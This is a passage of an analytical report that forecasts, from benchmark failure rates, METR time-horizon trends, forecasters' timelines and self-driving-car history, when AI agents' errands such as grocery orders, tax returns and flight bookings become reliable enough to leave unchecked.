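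People also react differently to failure. Novices gave up on troubled coding sessions about three times as often as others, and some may have doubted their ability to direct the agent. It would help to record whether someone who gives up on an agent's attempt at an errand then does it herself, tries again with clearer instructions, or drops it.

A company could test whether people read what they approve by occasionally showing volunteers a purchase with a deliberate mistake, such as the wrong month, and blocking the payment if they accept it. The share of these mistakes that volunteers catch would be far more informative than an approval rate of 93% or 97%.

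Varying the errands would separate the motives further. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) is a small start. In that study, 20 university students, who knew AI well but were mostly new to delegating, used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The tasks differed in how private the information was, how much an error would matter and whether it could be undone. A larger study with ordinary shoppers and real money could show whether people hold back because they fear a loss or because they don't want to give an agent access.

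On December 2, the price of the cheapest OpenAI subscription that includes Dots fell from $100 a month to $20. This provides a rough test of how price affects use, because Dots' reliability didn't suddenly change and so can't explain a jump in use. But new subscribers will differ from those who were willing to pay $100, and people shop more in December. The comparison should therefore track earlier subscribers separately to see whether they also start delegating more and checking less.

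## When will different kinds of errand become safe to leave unchecked?

If agents' failure rate on errands halves every six to twelve months, the weekly groceries should become safe to leave unchecked sometime between early 2028 and early 2029. The tax return would follow between 2029 and 2031, and the flight between 2030 and 2033. These projections start from agents' results on a hard test, so a repeat order from a familiar shop could be safe much sooner, and may be already. The dates depend more on the pace of improvement than on the starting point, and nobody has measured that pace for errands.

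### From a failure rate to a date

To work out a date, we need to know how often agents fail now, how often they can fail before checking becomes worthwhile, and how fast the failure rate is falling. If it halves every h months:

wait = h × log2(current failure rate / allowed failure rate)

The logarithm counts how many halvings are needed. The best agents in EverydayBench fail about 45% of tasks, and the groceries allow 10%. The failure rate is therefore 4.5 times too high, which takes 2.2 halvings to fix. Counting from December 2026:

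| Errand | Allowed failure rate | Halvings needed | Halving every 6 months | Halving every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly groceries | 10% | 2.2 | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| Tax return | 1.5% | 4.9 | May 2029 | November 2031 |
| Flight | 0.6% | 6.2 | January 2030 | February 2033 |

The six- and twelve-month figures come from METR's software trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's January 2026 revision, puts the time horizon's recent doubling time at 3.5 months, compared with seven months before 2024. If the hazard rate falls during a task as it would under a Weibull distribution with k = 0.6, halving the failure rate takes 1.67 doublings, or 5.8 months at the recent pace and 11.7 months at the older one.

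According to the essay, the slower pace should return in 2026 or 2027. AI companies sped up progress by expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Once this training uses a large share of a company's computing power, the company can't keep expanding it so quickly. The slowdown hadn't shown up by November 2026, when the doubling time was still about 3.6 months.

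### Is 45% the right place to start?

For routine errands, 45% is probably too pessimistic. EverydayBench's tasks are mostly open-ended research and planning, and its pass mark is strict. Huang and colleagues also grade agents on needs the user didn't mention but would reasonably expect them to cover, such as advice on preparing for the cold when moving from Florida to Minnesota. An agent that breaks the required output format scores zero on every part of the task, however good its research. Reordering last week's oat milk doesn't require open-ended research, attention to unstated needs or a set output format.

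ClawBench found that 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were wrong, which gives another starting point. For a repeat order from an existing account, the failure rate might be 5%, though this is a guess. In the next table, the earlier date in each range assumes that the failure rate halves every six months, and the later date assumes every twelve.

| Failure rate today | Weekly groceries | Tax return | Flight |
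|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | May to October 2027 | September 2028 to July 2030 | May 2029 to November 2031 |
| 5% | Already reliable enough | October 2027 to August 2028 | June 2028 to December 2029 |

If the starting failure rate is wrong by a factor of two, every date moves by only the time it takes the failure rate to halve. For the same reason, using a cheaper agent causes a limited delay. The 23 configurations in EverydayBench failed an average of 68% of tasks, and starting from 68% instead of 45% adds four to seven months.

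A more serious problem is that better models may not reduce some failures at all. Suppose that 5 of the 45 percentage points come from such failures, for example because the user never expressed a wish. The other 40 points would then have to fall to 5 before the groceries reach 90%, which takes three halvings instead of 2.2. The flight would never reach 99.4%, because a 5% failure rate is about eight times the 0.6% maximum. The user or the harness would have to deal with those failures some other way, for instance by confirming the time of the wedding before the agent starts.

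### Moving the date without a better agent

A change in the airline's terms can bring the date forward as much as a year or two of AI progress would. If changes are free and a reminder catches most wrong bookings, the agent needs to book the flight correctly 97.5% of the time instead of 99.4%. Starting from a 45% failure rate, it must halve its failures 4.2 times instead of about 6.2, which moves the dates to January 2029 and February 2031.

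A better review screen has the opposite effect. If checking the flight takes thirty seconds, the allowed failure rate falls to a sixteenth, and the agent's failure rate has to halve four more times, which takes another two to four years, before skipping the check makes sense. The user is still better off with the better screen, because the date when she can stop checking matters less to her than how much trouble the errand causes in the meantime.

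### The same scores can give 2028 or 2035

So far, the failure rate has halved at a steady pace. Extending that trend is one way to make a forecast, but the result depends heavily on which measure is extended. The best score on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. The success rate therefore grew more than sixteenfold, while the failure rate fell by only about 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%.

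The failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in 13 months. At that pace, it would halve about every 18 months, and agents would reach a 99% success rate after another 104 months, in mid-2035.

The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rose from 1 to 39 to about 0.7, a 27-fold increase. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which requires a further 141-fold increase. If the odds keep growing 27-fold every 13 months, that will take about 19 months, and agents will reach 99% in mid-2028. This projection assumes a steady rise in the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds.

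The July 2026 score of 15.8% allows a small test of the two rules. Someone who had only the October and July scores would have predicted 21% for November with the failure-rate rule and 31% with the odds rule. The actual score was 41.3%, so both predictions were too low, but the odds rule came closer.

This isn't enough to trust the 2028 date. The Center for AI Safety gave its July agents much better conditions than earlier ones had, including up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. Most of these improvements can be made only once. The failure-rate rule also works poorly when nearly every attempt fails, because raising the success rate from 2.5% to 5% doubles the successes but barely changes the failure rate.

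When success rates are near 100%, the odds rule and the failure-rate rule differ only in speed, because doubling the odds of success roughly halves the failure rate. Based on the Remote Labor Index scores, the failure rate would halve every 2.7 months under the odds rule and every 18 months under the failure-rate rule. If errands start at a 45% failure rate, the groceries would become safe to leave unchecked between about August 2027 and February 2030, and the flight between July 2028 and February 2036.

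METR's data imply something in between. Its logistic curve has a steepness of about 0.6 for recent models, so each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, agents starting from a 55% success rate would become reliable enough for the groceries in August 2028, the tax return in May 2030 and the flight in early 2031. These are probably the best single guesses available because they rest on many models and tasks rather than a few scores from one test, though most of the tasks involved software.

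### How long are the other disagreements?

Any disagreement about the length of task an agent can handle can be converted into time. Multiply the doubling time by the number of doublings in the gap:

extra time = doubling time × log2(size of the gap)

Ord, who slightly favours the Weibull curve, reports that it puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the logistic curve predicts. Closing a 20-fold gap takes 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at 131 days each. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, so agents would reach a given 99% horizon 15 to 23 months later under the Weibull curve than under the logistic.

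The 40- to 100-fold gap between software and visual computer use amounts to a lag of 1.9 to 2.4 years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured the gap using scores up to March 2025. The researchers who built OSWorld, one of the tests in that comparison, attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better tools could fix this quickly, closing part of the gap in less than two years. However, agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the page's underlying structure, so clicking can't be the whole problem.

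Adding this gap to the dates in the tables would count it twice. EverydayBench and ClawBench test agents on websites, so their failure rates already include any trouble agents have with those sites.

A forecast that starts from software does need to include the computer-use gap. An agent with a 16-hour software horizon in April 2026 had a 99% horizon of between 25 seconds and 14 minutes, depending on the curve. Booking the flight takes a person about an hour and a half. At 131 days per doubling, the 99% horizon would reach 90 minutes in 12 to 33 months, and closing the computer-use gap would take another 23 to 29. An agent would then succeed at 99% of such errands between early 2029 and mid-2031. These dates are close to those from the other method, which is mildly reassuring, though both depend on METR's trend continuing.

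This calculation also depends on the 99% horizon growing about as fast as the 50% one, as METR expects, and on longer errands being harder for agents. Longer projects weren't harder for agents on the Remote Labor Index, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons don't suit that kind of work. If the same is true of errands, agents' measured failure rate on an errand is a better starting point than the errand's length.

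### What forecasters expected

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop, though they said they were highly uncertain. In the story, companies in mid-2025 advertise personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. The assistants ask users to confirm purchases and struggle to become popular. People are uneasy at first about letting them buy things unchecked, but gradually trust them with more as their record improves.

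The first part was about right. OpenAI launched an agent in July 2025 that asked for approval before important actions, and an agent like Muse didn't attract millions of users until the autumn of 2026. Evidence of gradual trust is harder to find, because neither Muse nor Dots has let users skip approving purchases.

*AI 2027* also forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. Anthropic reported 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, so agents got there a few months late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress overall had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. If progress on errands also runs at 75% of the pace assumed in this section, the 13-month wait for the groceries becomes 17 months and the 37-month wait for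 the flight becomes 50.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, was much more cautious. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He meant agents that one could hire like employees or interns. He thought agents lacked intelligence, couldn't use computers well and didn't remember what people told them. His estimate of a decade was a rough intuition, based on about 15 years of watching AI predictions go wrong.

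His best argument is what he calls the "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as the first. If developers put in the same effort every month, this is equivalent to the rule that the failure rate halves at a steady pace, since each nine cuts failures tenfold, or about 3.3 halvings.

Karpathy recalled, though he wasn't sure of the count, that Tesla went through two or three nines in his five years there. That is one nine every 20 to 30 months, or a halving of the failure rate every six to nine months. Starting from a 45% failure rate, flight booking needs 1.9 more nines, so at Tesla's pace it would be reliable enough between January 2030 and August 2031. His argument about nines therefore allows for unchecked flight bookings well before his decade is up, though an employee has to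 do far more than book flights.

Public forecasting sites are little help in predicting when AI can run errands unchecked. The best-known AI questions on Metaculus are about when someone will announce a general AI system, and one version requires the system to assemble a complicated model car. An AI could meet that standard before anyone has measured how often it buys the wrong ticket, or long after it has stopped making that mistake.

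The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and began looking for alternatives to time horizons, partly because nobody knows how long a horizon such an AI would need.

Then in November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that companies and governments don't deliberately slow AI development, though the forecasters urge them to. The forecasts changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is now making progress at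 about twice its historical rate, mostly due to AI speeding up the research. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of an AI speed-up as large as the one they now infer at less than 4%.

If the November forecast is right, the dates in this section are too late, because an AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything should be able to book a flight. The dates assume steady halving, which doesn't account for AI that speeds up its own development. But such an AI might first exist only inside a company. Consumers would then have to wait for a product they could afford, and shops would have to allow it. It would also need to be right 99.4% of the time, and it could outdo experts without meeting that standard, since experts make mistakes too.

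Others have also shortened their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but also devotes a section to the many sceptics. A forecast that can move by a year in three months is weak support for any particular date, but the shift does suggest giving more weight to the six-month end of the range than to the twelve-month end.

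### Are self-driving cars a warning?

People who expect the last few percent of reliability to take years usually point to self-driving cars. Carnegie Mellon University showed a truck driving itself in 1986. Karpathy had a flawless ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought the technology was nearly ready. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, about six years after Karpathy's ride and 34 years after the truck.

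If OpenAI's July 2025 agent was equivalent to Karpathy's ride, adding six years would put unsupervised errands in mid-2031. The comparison is loose because the 2025 agent was far from flawless.

The cars' error rates make a better comparison than their launch dates. While companies tested with drivers on board, they had to tell California how often a person took over or the system disengaged. Google's cars averaged about 1,200 miles between such events in 2015, and Waymo's averaged about 13,000 in 2019, so the failure rate halved about every 14 months. These figures are rough because companies chose their own routes and partly decided what to count. METR found slower progress for Tesla, whose distance between failures doubled about every 20 months.

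| Source of the pace | Time per halving | Weekly groceries | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's memory of Tesla | 6 to 9 months | January to July 2028 | January 2030 to August 2031 |
| Waymo in California | 14 months | June 2029 | March 2034 |
| METR's figure for Tesla | 20 months | July 2030 | April 2037 |

Cars also needed far more halvings of their failure rate than errands do. In the interview, Patel estimates that human drivers make a mistake about once every 400,000 miles. If an average trip is ten miles, a car that matches them can be allowed to fail once in 40,000 trips, while the flight-booking errand can be allowed to fail about once in 156 bookings. That is a difference of eight halvings, which would take more than nine years at Waymo's pace. Much of the wait for driverless cars therefore came from having to meet a stricter standard than any errand in this report.

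The standard is lower than for self-driving cars because most errands can be undone. A shop can take back the wrong shampoo, and an airline may change a ticket, but nobody can reverse a crash. Developers can also let an agent make minor mistakes with real users and learn from them, which a car company can't do with pedestrians. Some errands, such as sending a private message, are more like driving because a mistake is permanent.

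Developers can also update every user's agent at once, so if they fix a mistake with calendar widgets on Monday, everyone can have the fix that afternoon. Waymo can update its software too, but it still has to buy cars, equip them with sensors and prepare each new city. Karpathy agreed with Patel that anything purely digital should spread much faster. But a bad update spreads just as quickly, so an errand that has worked for months could start failing for everyone on the same day.

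Patel also suggested that agents start with much of what self-driving teams took years to develop, such as the ability to recognise objects and some common sense about unfamiliar situations. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because he thought language models still had many gaps and general software work is much broader than driving. Errands probably fall in between. Booking a flight is a narrower job than programming, but a personal agent has to deal with thousands of websites, and some of their pages may be designed to trick it, which is a problem drivers seldom face.

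Karpathy also warned that an empty driver's seat can be misleading, because remote staff help the cars more than passengers might expect. A company could similarly advertise an agent as unsupervised while paying people to review difficult orders. Users might still get good service, but the reviewed orders would cost the company more to provide.

Waymo first removed the driver in a sunny suburb with wide roads that it had already mapped, rather than waiting until its cars could drive everywhere. A company could introduce agents the same way, letting them place repeat orders under $100 at a few cooperating supermarkets without approval while still requiring approval for everything else. Someone who shops at one of those supermarkets might stop checking her grocery orders in 2027 but still be approving her flights in 2031.
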